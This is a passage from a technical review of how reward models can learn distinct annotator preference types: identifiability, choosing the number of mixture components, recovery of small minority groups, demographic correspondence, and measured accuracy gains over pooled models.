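This shows that people differ, but not which types exist. Suppose instead that 29% of people always choose the long answer, 29% always choose the short one and 42% toss a coin. Two labels by the same person again agree 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 79% of the time. Telling these populations apart would take four labels per person, and even then the difference is small, since all four would agree 60% of the time with two types and 63% with three.

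K types have K choice rates on a given pair and K − 1 free population shares, which makes 2K − 1 unknowns. T labels per person supply only T independent quantities, so recovering the types from one pair requires at least 2K − 1 labels from each person. Annotators don't have to answer the same question repeatedly if a reward model can link their answers across different questions. But Zhang and colleagues note that a common technique for separating types needs at least three comparisons from the same type.

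With enough labels, one person's data would be sufficient to recover that person's w. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that if the feature differences in someone's comparisons span the whole feature space, the log odds of their choices form linear equations with a unique solution for w. But a model with 4,096 features needs at least 4,096 comparisons, far more than most annotators make. The person would also have to answer each comparison many times for the analyst to know its log odds.

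### Repeats and abstentions

Some annotators may have no preference at all, but a form that offers only A and B makes them choose anyway. Saravanan and colleagues allow for this by giving each person some chance of preferring A, preferring B or having a non-binary response, such as a tie or a refusal. When the form requires a choice, a non-binary response becomes a fair coin toss. Code A as +1, B as −1 and a non-binary response as 0, and let m be a person's average response to a question. Three quantities then describe the population:

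- μ, the average of m, is the average preference;
- τ, the variance of m across people, is persistent disagreement;
- α is the share of non-binary responses.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous binary labels determine μ and nothing else about a question. They are compatible with every combination of τ and α for which

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

If labels split 50/50, everyone may be wavering (τ = 0, α = 0), the population may be permanently divided (τ = 1, α = 0), or nobody may have a preference (τ = 0, α = 1). A developer might want to average out the noise in the first case, personalise in the second, and ask a better question in the third. In the sleep example, μ is 0.48, so τ could be anything from 0 to 0.77.

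Repeated labels determine τ, the covariance between two labels by the same person, which is 0.41 in the sleep example. An option to abstain determines α. Neither can replace the other, because a person who answers inconsistently may be wavering between A and B or may have no preference.

The result for repeated labels assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their lasting tastes. Memory can violate this. If everyone tosses a coin the first time, then copies that answer 58% of the time and tosses again otherwise, their two labels agree 79% of the time, the same rate as with two opposed types. Undecided annotators also may not choose evenly. If they tend to pick the longer response, binary labels don't even give the correct average preference.

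### What can be learned without the types

A developer may not need to recover the whole mixture. Voting rules such as the Borda count depend only on how often people choose one response over another. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) identifies these conditional choice probabilities as the information in pairwise data, regardless of how the choices were generated.

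Average reward can sometimes be recovered too. The divided and partly indifferent populations give the same choices, but they also have the same average reward gap, 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.32. When rewards are linear and two responses differ in a feature by a small amount d, the share of people who choose the one with more of it is approximately

½ + d × (average weight on the feature) / 4.

Comparisons between nearly identical responses therefore show which response has the higher average reward, even if the types are hidden. The impossibility theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues doesn't assume linear rewards, so it doesn't rule this out. In the Pell Grant example, only 41% of users choose the answer that mentions the grant, although its average reward is higher. If an answer could say a tenth as much about the grant and have a tenth of the effect on each user's reward, 50.9% would choose it. But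 a developer would need about 11,000 comparisons to be confident that the rate was above half, and it isn't clear what a tenth of a mention would be.

This average also assumes that one unit of reward means the same for everyone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that optimising for preferences is not welfare analysis unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation.

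To protect the worst-off group, the developer has to know whether anyone wants short answers. The divided and partly indifferent populations differ on this, but the developer can't learn it from the average.

When the data don't determine a quantity, they may still put limits on it. To find these limits, Scheid and colleagues compute the highest and lowest values of the quantity across all taste distributions that reproduce the observed choice rates. The choice rates and the quantity are both averages over the distribution, so each limit can be found with a linear program. If the data impose r restrictions, a distribution with at most r + 2 distinct tastes can produce any value in the range. A short list of types is therefore enough to find the limits, even if the population isn't divided into types. However, searching only a coarse grid of tastes can make the range look narrower than it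 is.

The same approach gives limits on how many people prefer the short answer in the sleep example, where the true figure is 20%.

| What the analyst knows | Share who prefer the short answer |
|---|---|
| 74% of anonymous labels favour the long answer | 0% to 52% |
| Also, two labels by one person disagree 18% of the time | 8% to 44% |

The anonymous labels don't rule out a narrow majority that prefers the short answer, because that majority might prefer it only slightly while everyone else always chooses the long one. Repeated labels prove that a minority exists but leave its size very uncertain.

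Identifiers can also help a developer who has no interest in types. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that RLHF can recover any weighted average of people's reward parameters if the developer can weight labels by annotator. Anonymous labels allow at most one solution. In the sleep example, giving the majority 86% of the weight instead of 80% would make the pooled model learn the true average gap of 1.32. But to calculate the 86%, the developer needs to know how consistently each group chooses, which requires estimating people's preferences first.

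### Data that would settle the question

The cheapest useful study would measure how much of the disagreement between annotators persists when the same person answers again. For each of 1,000 existing questions, a developer could collect two labels from one annotator and one from another. These 3,000 labels would be enough to estimate the average gap between how often annotators disagree with each other and how often they disagree with themselves, to within about four percentage points. The gap is 20 points in the sleep example. Waiting several days before the repeat and swapping the order of the responses would reduce the effect of memory, and adding a "no preference" button would show how often the form had forced a choice.

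Measuring persistent disagreement on each question separately takes much more data. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated pairs and 61,000 anonymous labels to classify one question with 95% confidence if τ and α are each 0.1 away from the thresholds for action. This bound is conservative, and their simulations used 512 anonymous labels per question and no more than 64 repeated pairs, although the cases were further from the thresholds.

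To recover types, a developer would also need many annotators to answer the same core questions, with each answer linked to an annotator identifier. Each question should offer at least three responses to rank, and preferably four. The developer should write or select the responses so that qualities such as length and thoroughness vary separately. InstructGPT's contractors ranked several responses at a time, so collecting rankings is practical. The Community Alignment prompts that many annotators share would be a good place to add repeated labels.

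Even this study might not show whether people fall into types or differ by degree. If each person answers a question T times, the data determine only the first T moments of the distribution of choice rates, and a small set of types can always match those moments exactly.

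## How many types to fit, and whether small groups survive

Even with repeated labels and full rankings, a developer who fits types has to choose K, the number of types. They can't choose it by how well the model fits the data, because a model with K + 1 types can reproduce any model with K types by giving the extra type a share of zero or making it a copy of another type. The highest achievable likelihood therefore never falls as types are added.

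Statisticians would normally test whether the improvement from adding a type is larger than chance would produce. When an ordinary added parameter has no effect, twice the gain in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution. Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018) explain in *Model Selection for Mixture Models* why this test fails for mixtures. A superfluous type has a share of zero, which is at the boundary of the allowed range, and its reward function could be anything because the type has no members. A developer can find the right distribution by simulating many datasets from the K-type model and fitting both K and K + 1 types to each. With language models, this would mean training hundreds of reward models.

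There may also be no true number of types. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) studies Bayesian models that infer the number of components from the data. If the assumed shape of the components is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular number goes to zero as the data grow, because the model keeps adding components to correct the shape. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) describes such errors as frequent, perhaps universal, in practice. The theory mostly concerns continuous measurements, but models of annotator types have the same weakness, since people of one type never have exactly the same preferences.

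### Criteria that charge for each type

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts a charge for complexity from the fit:

BIC = −2 ln L + ν ln n.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is −2 ln L + ν ln n, where L is the maximised likelihood, ν is the number of free parameters and n is the number of annotators. Lower values are better, so adding a type improves BIC if it raises the log-likelihood by more than ½ ln n per added parameter. The Akaike criterion (AIC) uses a penalty of 2 per parameter instead of ln n, and Celeux and colleagues note that it tends to select too many components. BIC selects the true number in large samples if the model is right and some technical conditions hold. Celeux and colleagues report that on real data it often keeps favouring more components, up to the largest number tried.

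The integrated complete-data likelihood criterion (ICL) also charges for doubt about who belongs where. In the form given by *A Bayesian Finite Mixture Model Approach for Mixed-type Data Clustering* (2026), it puts each annotator entirely in their most probable type. Writing γᵢ for the responsibility of that type, this gives

ICL = BIC − 2 Σᵢ ln γᵢ.

Another common form replaces −ln γᵢ with the entropy of the annotator's responsibilities, −Σₖ γᵢₖ ln γᵢₖ, which is at least as large. The 2026 paper prints this entropy version without the factor of 2. According to *Choosing the number of clusters in a finite mixture model* (2014), BIC estimates the number of components in the mixture, while ICL estimates the number of separate clusters visible in the data.

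### What a 5% group contributes

Suppose 1,000 annotators each choose between long and short answers 20 times. Of these, 950 choose the long answer 90% of the time, and the other 50 have different tastes. The small group supplies 1,000 of the 20,000 labels. The table shows the average gain in log-likelihood from adding a second type with the correct share and choice rate, and how many parameters that type could add and still be selected under each criterion.

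| Small group chooses long | Labels per annotator | Gain in log-likelihood | Parameters BIC accepts | Parameters ICL accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 20 | 1,399 | 405 | 405 |
| 70% of the time | 20 | 37 | 10 | None |
| 70% of the time | 40 | 131 | 37 | 33 |

A second type needs at least two parameters here, a share and a choice rate. Both criteria easily detect a small group with opposite tastes. In the second row, BIC still detects the group if its reward function is simple, but ICL rejects it because 20 labels per person leave too much doubt about who belongs to it. With 20 more labels from each person, ICL accepts the group too. Recruiting another 1,000 people who give 20 labels each would produce the same total number of labels and let BIC accept a second type with 19 parameters, but ICL would still reject the group.

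If each type has its own linear layer over 4,096 features, BIC rejects the second type in every row. This is weak evidence against the group, because BIC assumes that the data can determine every parameter, and 1,000 labels can't determine 4,096 weights. With a large reward model, a developer has to share most parameters between types or use a different criterion.

A group that makes up 5% of annotators would have few members in existing datasets. It would include about three of the 60 training annotators in the MaxMin-RLHF experiment and six of the 115 in HH. In PRISM it would include 75 people, with roughly 1,400 comparisons in total, and in Community Alignment about 180, with about 12,000.

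### How a small group disappears

If the developer fits too few types, the model assigns a small group of annotators to whichever large type predicts their choices least badly. They then have little influence on that type's reward function, just as they would in a pooled model.

Adding a type doesn't necessarily capture a small group, because the fit uses the new type wherever it raises the likelihood most. Suppose the annotators also answer an equal number of questions about tone, with half choosing the warmer answer 90% of the time and half 10%. If the memberships were known, dividing everyone by tone would raise the log-likelihood by 0.37 per tone question, while separating the 5% who choose long answers only 10% of the time would raise it by 0.08 per length question. A model with two types would therefore divide the annotators by tone. Representing the small group fully takes four types,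 because its members also disagree about tone, and each further independent disagreement doubles the number.

### Held-out choices and repeated fits

A more direct check is to withhold some annotators, fit different numbers of types to the rest, and compute the likelihood of the withheld annotators' choices. Unlike the training likelihood, this likelihood can fall when an added type is useless. But small groups barely affect it. In the second row of the table, 200 withheld annotators would include about ten from the small group. The expected gain from adding a type is 7 units of log-likelihood, with a standard deviation of about 6, so chance could easily hide it. Accuracy would not change, because everyone is more likely to choose the long answer.

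The developer can also refit the model from new starting points, or on random halves of the annotators, and check whether the same groups reappear. Groups that change each time are not worth interpreting, but even stable groups may be artificial, since an algorithm could split a continuous range of tastes in the middle every time.

### Letting the data set the number

Nonparametric maximum likelihood doesn't fix K. It searches over every possible distribution G of reward weights β for the one that maximises

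Σᵢ ln ∫ Lᵢ(β) dG(β),

where Lᵢ(β) is the probability of observation i under weights β. In the version that Li and colleagues study, each observation is one comparison with its own draw of β, so the method needs no annotator identifiers. If β must stay within a fixed radius, some best-fitting distribution has at most n + 1 points, where n is now the number of comparisons. Without that limit a best fit may not exist, because the likelihood can keep rising as points move off to infinity.

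The algorithm starts with many candidate points placed at random. It moves every point in the direction that improves the fit, recomputes all the shares, and repeats. Points with a share of zero also move, so they can become useful later. In simulations, the method predicted choices about as well as an EM algorithm given the true number of types. EM fixed at six types did well when there were six or fewer, but got worse as the number rose above six.

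The number of points is not an estimate of the number of groups. When Li and colleagues simulated eight types and used held-out likelihood to choose between 2 and 64 candidate points, they selected more than eight in 47 of 50 runs with three features and in 46 of 50 with fifty. The extra points helped prediction, or at least did little harm. The theory is also weakest for small groups. The proof that the algorithm recovers the true choice probabilities assumes every type's share is above some fixed minimum, and the error bounds may get worse as that minimum approaches zero.

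A Dirichlet process lets a Bayesian model infer the number of clusters instead of fixing it in advance. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli, 2026) uses one to group people whose rankings vary around a shared consensus ranking. The sampler reassigns one person at a time. The probability of joining an existing cluster is proportional to the cluster's current size multiplied by how well it fits that person's choices. The probability of starting a new cluster is proportional to a constant ψ multiplied by the average fit of a cluster drawn from the prior.

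In simulations, 100 people in groups of 50, 25 and 25 each made about 30 pairwise comparisons among 30 items. The Dirichlet process found three clusters in 26 of 30 datasets. The usual approach, looking for a bend in a plot of fit against the number of clusters, found three clusters in 10 of the 30. But the smallest group was a quarter of the population, and the data came from the same model that was fitted. On real film ratings, two, six and eight clusters all looked reasonable from the plot, while the Dirichlet process gave two clusters a probability of about 98%. That probability depends on ψ and on the assumed shape of the clusters.

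### Do algorithms recover groups they should find?

The adjusted Rand index measures how well an algorithm's groups match the true ones. It looks at every pair of annotators and finds R, the fraction of pairs on which the two groupings agree, either by putting both people together or by separating them. If E is the value of R expected from random groups of the same sizes, the index is

(R − E) / (1 − E).

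In Zuccato and colleagues' simulated pairwise data, the method scored 0.79 on average when it found the right number of clusters, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters, of whom twenty preferred concise answers, twenty detailed ones and twenty technical ones. The algorithm clustered raters by the average embedding of the responses they preferred, together with response length, and chose three clusters using the silhouette score. The clusters scored 0.443 for how well they matched the raters' true groups. If the mistakes were spread evenly, that would mean about one rater in five was in the wrong cluster.

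Separate reward models for the clusters still raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%, but the baseline is suspiciously weak because it is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The study also doesn't test whether a small group survives, because all three of its groups are the same size, including the two labeled minorities.

A high adjusted Rand index doesn't show that an algorithm has recovered the small groups. Suppose the true groups have 475, 475 and 50 members, and an algorithm recovers the two large groups but puts everyone from the small one into the first. The index is still 0.90. Researchers who care about minorities need to report recovery for each group separately.

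Chawla and colleagues used simulated data to test when the scores in their mixture of orderings can be recovered. Their model assigns a component to each comparison instead of each person. They varied the number of components, the correlation between the components' scores and the share of choices made by coin toss. Recovery failed when many components had highly correlated scores. It also failed when coin tosses dominated, regardless of the number of components. The correlation between true and estimated scores was 1.00 with one component. With five it was 0.95 in the example they show, and most of the error was in the two smallest components. They report in the main text that recovery is reliable up to four components, but in the appendix they tested one, two, three and five. Recovery is likely to be harder with real choices, because the simulated data came from the model itself.

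The form of the data also matters. In simulations for *MoPLEx* (2026), an algorithm given only pairwise choices was barely better than chance at assigning people to three or four types, and increasing the training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 did not fix this.

### Keeping small groups

Stratified recruitment means recruiting more people from categories where a small group may be common. Suppose one region has a fifth of the population, and 15% of people there have a taste that 2.5% of people have elsewhere, so 5% have it overall. If the developer recruits half the annotators from that region, people with the taste make up 8.75% of the sample. The developer then has to weight the shares back to the real population. Stratified recruitment doesn't help if the taste is equally common in every category the developer can observe, in which case collecting more labels from each person is a better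 use of money.

A minimum cluster size stops the algorithm from wasting types on a few unusual annotators, but it can harm the small groups it is supposed to protect. With a minimum of 10%, a type for the 5% group has to include an equal number of outsiders, so half its training data come from people with other tastes.

A prior on the shares can discourage small types or allow them. The common choice is a Dirichlet prior, whose density is proportional to Πₖ wₖ^(e−1). When EM maximises the likelihood times this prior, setting e to 4 has the same effect on the shares as adding three imaginary annotators to every type, which favours types of similar size. Setting e to 0.5 removes half an annotator from each, which allows very small types. Celeux and colleagues show this with enzyme measurements. With e at 4, a fourth component split the largest one, which held 61% of the data, into pieces of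 38% and 23%. With e at 0.5, the fourth component instead captured a few extreme observations, with a share of 1.2%. Both fits closely resembled the one with three components, so whether a small group appeared depended more on the prior than on the data.

Proportional clustering rules guarantee groups representation based on their size. With n annotators and K types, no group of at least n / K annotators should all be better served by the same alternative type than by the fitted types. Such a solution doesn't always exist, so algorithms aim for an approximate version. With 1,000 annotators and ten types, the guarantee covers only groups of at least 100, so the 5% group isn't covered unless the developer fits at least 20 types.

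### Small groups that are not minorities of taste

A tiny cluster may consist of careless or dishonest annotators. In the second row of the table, the people who choose long answers 70% of the time could have the same taste as everyone else but pay less attention. In *TRAIL-IRL*, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) warn that models that assume all choices are equally random can mistake differences in randomness for differences in preference. Their model pairs each reward function with several levels of randomness. They tested it on the routes of migrating storks, but the idea applies to annotators too. If multiplying the majority's rewards by 0.39 predicts the small group's choices as well as a new reward function does, there is no evidence that its members want anything different.

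Opposite preferences are harder to interpret. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, fit one shared reward function and give each annotator k a trust score αₖ:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(αₖ(r(A) − r(B))).

Annotators who choose at random get a trust score near zero. Those who consistently oppose the shared reward get a negative score, and the method in effect reverses their labels. This can recover useful information from saboteurs if most annotators are reliable. But in the sleep example, it would give a negative score to the 20% who sincerely want short answers and count their choices as evidence for long ones. Reversing the sign of every reward and trust score leaves the predictions unchanged, so only the assumption of a reliable majority determines which side the method treats as honest.

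Questions with a known answer can help distinguish sabotage from a real difference in preference. A saboteur who reverses every choice will also choose wrong sums and invented facts, while a person who wants short answers will choose the correct sum and the short explanation.

### What would settle the number

Celeux and colleagues call the question of how many types to fit ill-posed, because the right number depends on what the mixture is for. To predict choices, a developer can add types until the held-out likelihood stops improving, and a few too many do little harm. If the types determine which policies to train, the budget for training and checking those policies may limit the number of types first.

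The claim that a small group exists needs stronger evidence. A developer could fit the types on one set of annotators, hold the reward functions fixed, and recruit a second set to answer new questions on which the types disagree. If the group is real, a similar share of the new annotators should match it, and its reward function should predict those annotators' later choices better than the majority's does.

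Failing to find a small group is weak evidence that none exists unless the procedure could have detected one. The developer could test this by taking a real dataset, replacing the labels of a random 5% of annotators with simulated choices from a known reward function, and checking whether the procedure finds that group. Repeating the test with smaller groups and milder differences would show which minorities the procedure misses.

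## Do the recovered types match demographic or value groups?

A developer who finds a stable type knows only that its members choose alike. Researchers disagree about whether those members are also likely to be demographically similar. Chakraborty and colleagues expect them to share a background, such as race, age or gender. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, instead group annotators by how they label, and expect demographics to predict those groups poorly.

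The answer matters for fairness. A developer may promise that a policy will serve every learned type tolerably well, as max-min training tries to do. This promise may still fail a social group, because people within a type differ. If everyone in a type wanted exactly the same thing, the promise would cover every social group, since each group is a mixture of types. Suppose 5% of annotators are religious and want replies that affirm their faith, and the algorithm divides annotators by whether they prefer long or short answers. If religious annotators make up 5% of each type, both reward functions will favour secular replies and the promise will not help them. The promise reliably protects religious annotators only if they dominate some type.

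Most method papers can't show whether recovered types match demographic or value groups, because the researchers built the groups into their data. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 annotators with conflicting instructions, and in a smaller test on film reviews they wrote rules under which 80% of users preferred positive sentiment and 20% preferred brevity. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated the country groups in their EM-DPO data. Recovering such groups shows that an algorithm works when preferences divide the way its designers assumed, but real preferences may divide differently.

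### A clear difference that explains very little

Three claims are easy to confuse: that social groups differ on average, that demographics explain much of the variation between individuals, and that clusters fitted without demographics will recover the groups. The sleep example shows how different these claims can be. In it, 20% of annotators belong to the type that prefers short answers. Suppose this type makes up 25% of annotators under 40 and 15% of those over 40, with equal numbers in each age group.

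The younger group then chooses the long answer 70% of the time and the older group 78%. With 1,000 people in each group, the difference in type shares is more than five standard errors, so the averages clearly differ. But age explains only

0.05² / (0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 1.6%

of the variance in type membership, where 0.05 is each age group's distance from the overall share. Knowing someone's age improves the average log-likelihood of a choice by 0.004, compared with 0.25 for knowing their type. It never changes the best guess, which is "long" at any age. An algorithm that put every annotator in the correct type would have an adjusted Rand index of only 0.01 against the age groups.

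### Do group averages differ?

The recovered types match demographic or value groups for some questions. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) found that age, politics and education predicted annotators' judgments of whether a pair of sentences received fair treatment. The odds of answering "not unfair" were 0.56 times as high for people without a high school education as for people with at least a bachelor's degree. If half the people with degrees gave that answer, about 36% of the less educated group would. This gap is sizeable, but it would account for only about 2% of the variance in individual answers even if the two groups were equally large.

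In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), raters made about 23,000 judgments on which of two actions was preferable in a given situation. They chose the action that expressed a particular psychological trait at a consistent rate across nationality, age and gender, although most lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Raters may still have disagreed within each group, since the rates would also match if every group contained the same two opposed camps.

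### How much do demographics explain?

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, compared how well annotators' demographics and their own rating records predict their ratings. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. One dataset was part of DICES, which Aroyo and colleagues built to study disagreement about chatbot safety. They trained a language model to predict each rating from the text alone, the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus an identifier for the annotator.

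For annotators in the training data, demographics improved predictions somewhat, and the annotator identifier improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identifier made no substantial difference. For new annotators, demographics barely improved predictions over the text alone.

The contrast suggests that the model was using demographics to recognise individuals. If only one annotator is an Asian woman in her late thirties with a graduate degree, that description identifies her. When Orlikowski and colleagues split up the annotators to check this, most of the improvement came from people with a unique combination of traits, and people with a common combination showed no consistent gain.

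These results probably understate how much demographics can improve predictions. The model had data from only 86 people to learn how background affects safety ratings, and the four traits did not include political affiliation. The researchers also scored predicted categories, which can miss real differences in probability, as the age example shows. They cite a contrary result by Fleisig and colleagues, in which demographics improved predictions and identifiers made them worse.

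Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, avoid the scoring problem by measuring how much each kind of information reduces the log loss on ratings by new people. A person's earlier ratings reduced it most. Demographics generally gave a small, statistically insignificant improvement, including on DICES. The exception was OpinionQA, a set of American opinion surveys. Political affiliation was highly predictive there, as expected given that many of the questions are political.

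PRISM is closer to the data that reward models use. In *SynthesizeMe!*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) selected PRISM comparisons on which five language models disagreed, then had Llama models of three sizes predict the user's choice. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points.

| What the model knows about the user | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
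| Demographics | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Selected past choices | 51.7% | 54.9% | 57.8% |

Demographics helped the smallest model but not the largest, which benefited more from past choices. All the figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so neither kind of information explains much here.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM, made a similar comparison with real users. After two years, 530 of the original participants returned to talk to several chatbots without knowing which was which. One chatbot's prompt contained the participant's demographics, either alone or with a summary of their stated preferences and past choices. The two versions did about equally well. However, participants preferred a model trained on everyone's pooled choices to this chatbot, so it may simply have made poor use of the information in its prompt.

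Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested whether demographics predict how PRISM participants use the rating scale. Raj fitted a line for each of 1,394 participants that converts a shared reward into that person's scores. The slope measures how widely someone spreads their scores, and the offset measures how generous they are. Raj tested both against age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English. Only the link between gender and generosity survived correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. Demographics could still predict which responses people prefer, because adding ten points to all of someone's scores doesn't change their preferences.

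The percentage of variance that demographics explain depends on which variance is counted. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate of about 8% for sexism annotations, but much of the variance in those annotations comes from the tweets, since some are plainly sexist and others plainly aren't. In a model of tweet labels, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) estimated a variance between tweets of 33.7, about ten times the variance of the logistic noise. If tweets account for most of the total variance, that 8% could be a large part of the differences between annotators. To judge whether types match social groups, a researcher needs to know how much of the variance between annotators those groups explain, after removing noise such as the inconsistent scores that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM.

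### Do clusters recover the groups?

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether clusters of annotators match demographic groups, using 348 people who had labelled English tweets as sexist or not. They clustered the annotators by how often they chose "sexist", how often they agreed with the majority and how evenly they split their answers between the two labels. Annotators in the three resulting clusters labelled an average of 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets as sexist. Cluster membership had no significant association with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country.

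The test could have missed moderate associations. If half of all annotators had some trait, including 40% of the lowest cluster and 60% of the highest, a test of this size would miss the difference about half the time. The clusters are also noisy because each group of six annotators saw a separate batch of about 57 tweets, so a person could land in the highest cluster by receiving a more sexist batch.

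Sorensen and colleagues got a more mixed result. Their algorithm describes each cluster in words and puts each person in the cluster whose description best predicts some of that person's ratings. Two clusters preserved 60% of the usable information about raters in DICES and 51% in OpinionQA. Where demographics predicted ratings, the clusters tended to match demographic groups, even though the algorithm hadn't used demographic data. But the four DICES clusters cut across every demographic category. The clusters also predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. However, this comparison favours the clusters, because assigning a person to a cluster requires some of their ratings.

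*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) offers evidence that they do match. It trained a vector for each annotator, moving the vectors of people who labelled alike closer together. Among 2,316 annotators of hate speech, white and non-white annotators occupied noticeably different regions, and income groups separated partially. In a second dataset, on toxic comments, people who considered religion important formed a more compact region. This counts as independent recovery only if the training made no use of demographics. Regions on a plot can also look distinct even when many individuals fall in another group's region.

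The OpinionQA clusters come from survey answers. The other clusters come from ratings of single texts, where people can differ simply in how strict they are. Strictness largely cancels out when someone compares two responses, as an offset does in PRISM. Clusters of preferences could therefore match social groups better or worse than clusters of safety or sexism ratings do.

### Values instead of demographics

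Measured values might match preference types better than demographics do, since two people of the same age and country may disagree about religion. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study of sexism labels in which attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics. Sorensen and colleagues' value profiles, short descriptions of what a person seems to care about, carried more information than demographics in every dataset that allowed the comparison except OpinionQA. But a language model wrote those profiles from the person's own ratings, so although they summarise behaviour well, they can't provide outside evidence of what a cluster means.

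For the Community Alignment project, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses that expressed opposite poles of two World Values Survey dimensions, traditional versus secular values and security versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country, so nationality is a poor proxy for a person's values. The overall distribution had a single peak near the balanced responses, which does not support the idea of separate groups.

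However, that single peak is weak evidence against camps. Each person saw 20 prompts, about 14 of them on these two dimensions, so each score is based on about seven choices if the prompts were evenly divided. Someone who chose at random among the traditional, balanced and secular responses would get scores with a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough noise to merge two moderately separated camps into one peak and to make people look more varied than they are.

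Zhang and colleagues also give a reason to distrust null results from PRISM. When they sampled four responses from a language model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. Even when they relabelled PRISM's responses according to each value, standard training methods struggled to learn the values because the responses were too alike. Religious and secular participants could therefore disagree deeply without it showing in PRISM. The dataset also hides some differences of style because its designers told the models to keep responses under 50 words.

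### A direct test

Community Alignment would be a good starting point for a study of real preferences. Its candidate responses vary in the values they express, it identifies annotators, and it includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Researchers would need to add some repeated comparisons to measure noise and a values questionnaire, which annotators should complete before they see any responses. They would also need more choices per person on shared prompts, because with ten annotators for each of the 2,582 prompts, the average person would have made only about seven choices.

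Researchers could fit types to half of each person's choices without using demographics or values. They could then predict the other half from type, demographics, values and combinations of these, and score the predictions by log-likelihood. The analysis should include interactions between traits. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) adds separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics in its main model, which would miss a taste found only among young conservatives. Researchers should also look for types within each country, because annotators in different countries often read responses in different languages. An apparent national type might reflect how well the responses were written in that country's language, such as Portuguese.

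For fairness, the most useful comparison is between how well a group's reward function and the reward functions of its members' types predict the same people's choices. Suppose a reward function fitted to some religious annotators predicts the later choices of other religious annotators much better than the reward functions of their types do. Then a guarantee for the types will not protect religious annotators.

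## How much better than a single reward model?

Published gains in accuracy over a pooled reward model range from zero to more than 35 percentage points, where accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons on which the model gives a higher reward to the response the person chose. The largest gains come from simulated users, tested on comparisons that researchers selected because those users disagreed. On real people, the gains have mostly been under two points, although few tests trained both kinds of model on the same data.

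### Simulated users who always disagree

Poddar and colleagues ran their main test on UltraFeedback-P. One version has two types of annotator, one choosing by helpfulness and the other by honesty. It keeps only the pairs on which the two disagree, about 4,000 of the 64,000 in the original UltraFeedback data. Because of this filter, any pooled model scores near 50%, however good it is.

With four types, they dropped each user's ties and the pairs on which all four types agreed. A pooled model can then do slightly better than chance by predicting the majority preference.

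Kim and Kim later compared VPL, the latent-vector method of Poddar and colleagues, with their own swap-guided method (SPL) on a larger dataset made from the same source.

| Data and base model | Pooled | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, two types, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% | – |
| Filtered, two types, Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 76.4% | – |
| Filtered, four types, GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% | – |
| Larger, two types, Llama 3.2 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
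| Larger, two types, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Larger, four types, Llama 3.2 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Larger, four types, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

VPL's lead of 25 to 29 points with two types disappears in the larger dataset, probably because Kim and Kim kept the pairs on which the types agree. They don't say so, but each type has exactly 30,839 examples in both the two-type and the four-type data. If they had kept only the pairs on which types disagree, they would have had more pairs with four types than with two, as Poddar and colleagues did (about 7,500 against 4,000). The pooled model's 62% also suggests that the users often agree.

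Agreement among annotators lowers the possible gain and probably also makes posterior collapse more likely. VPL collapsed in both four-type rows of the larger dataset. It didn't collapse in the two-type rows, but it did no better than pooling there. The two sets of results are compatible because VPL can learn who the user is when nothing else predicts the choice, but often fails when the text alone predicts a fair share of choices.

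SPL's gain of 4.5 to 4.8 points with four types is clear, but its gain of about one point with two types is less certain than it looks. The standard deviations of at most 0.2 points measure only the variation between training runs. The test set has 6,042 examples, which adds a sampling error of about 0.6 points to each accuracy.

A smaller experiment by Poddar and colleagues gives an idea of how much better VPL could do. From the four-type data, they kept only the user who cares about honesty. The pooled model and VPL both predicted about 77% of that user's choices. If the other three types are equally predictable, a model that always knew the user's type would also reach 77%, and VPL closes only about a third of the gap between 53.5% and 77%. Its errors probably come more from misjudging the user's type than from scoring the responses wrongly. It saw between two and eight of each user's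 earlier choices, and some of those choices don't distinguish between certain types.

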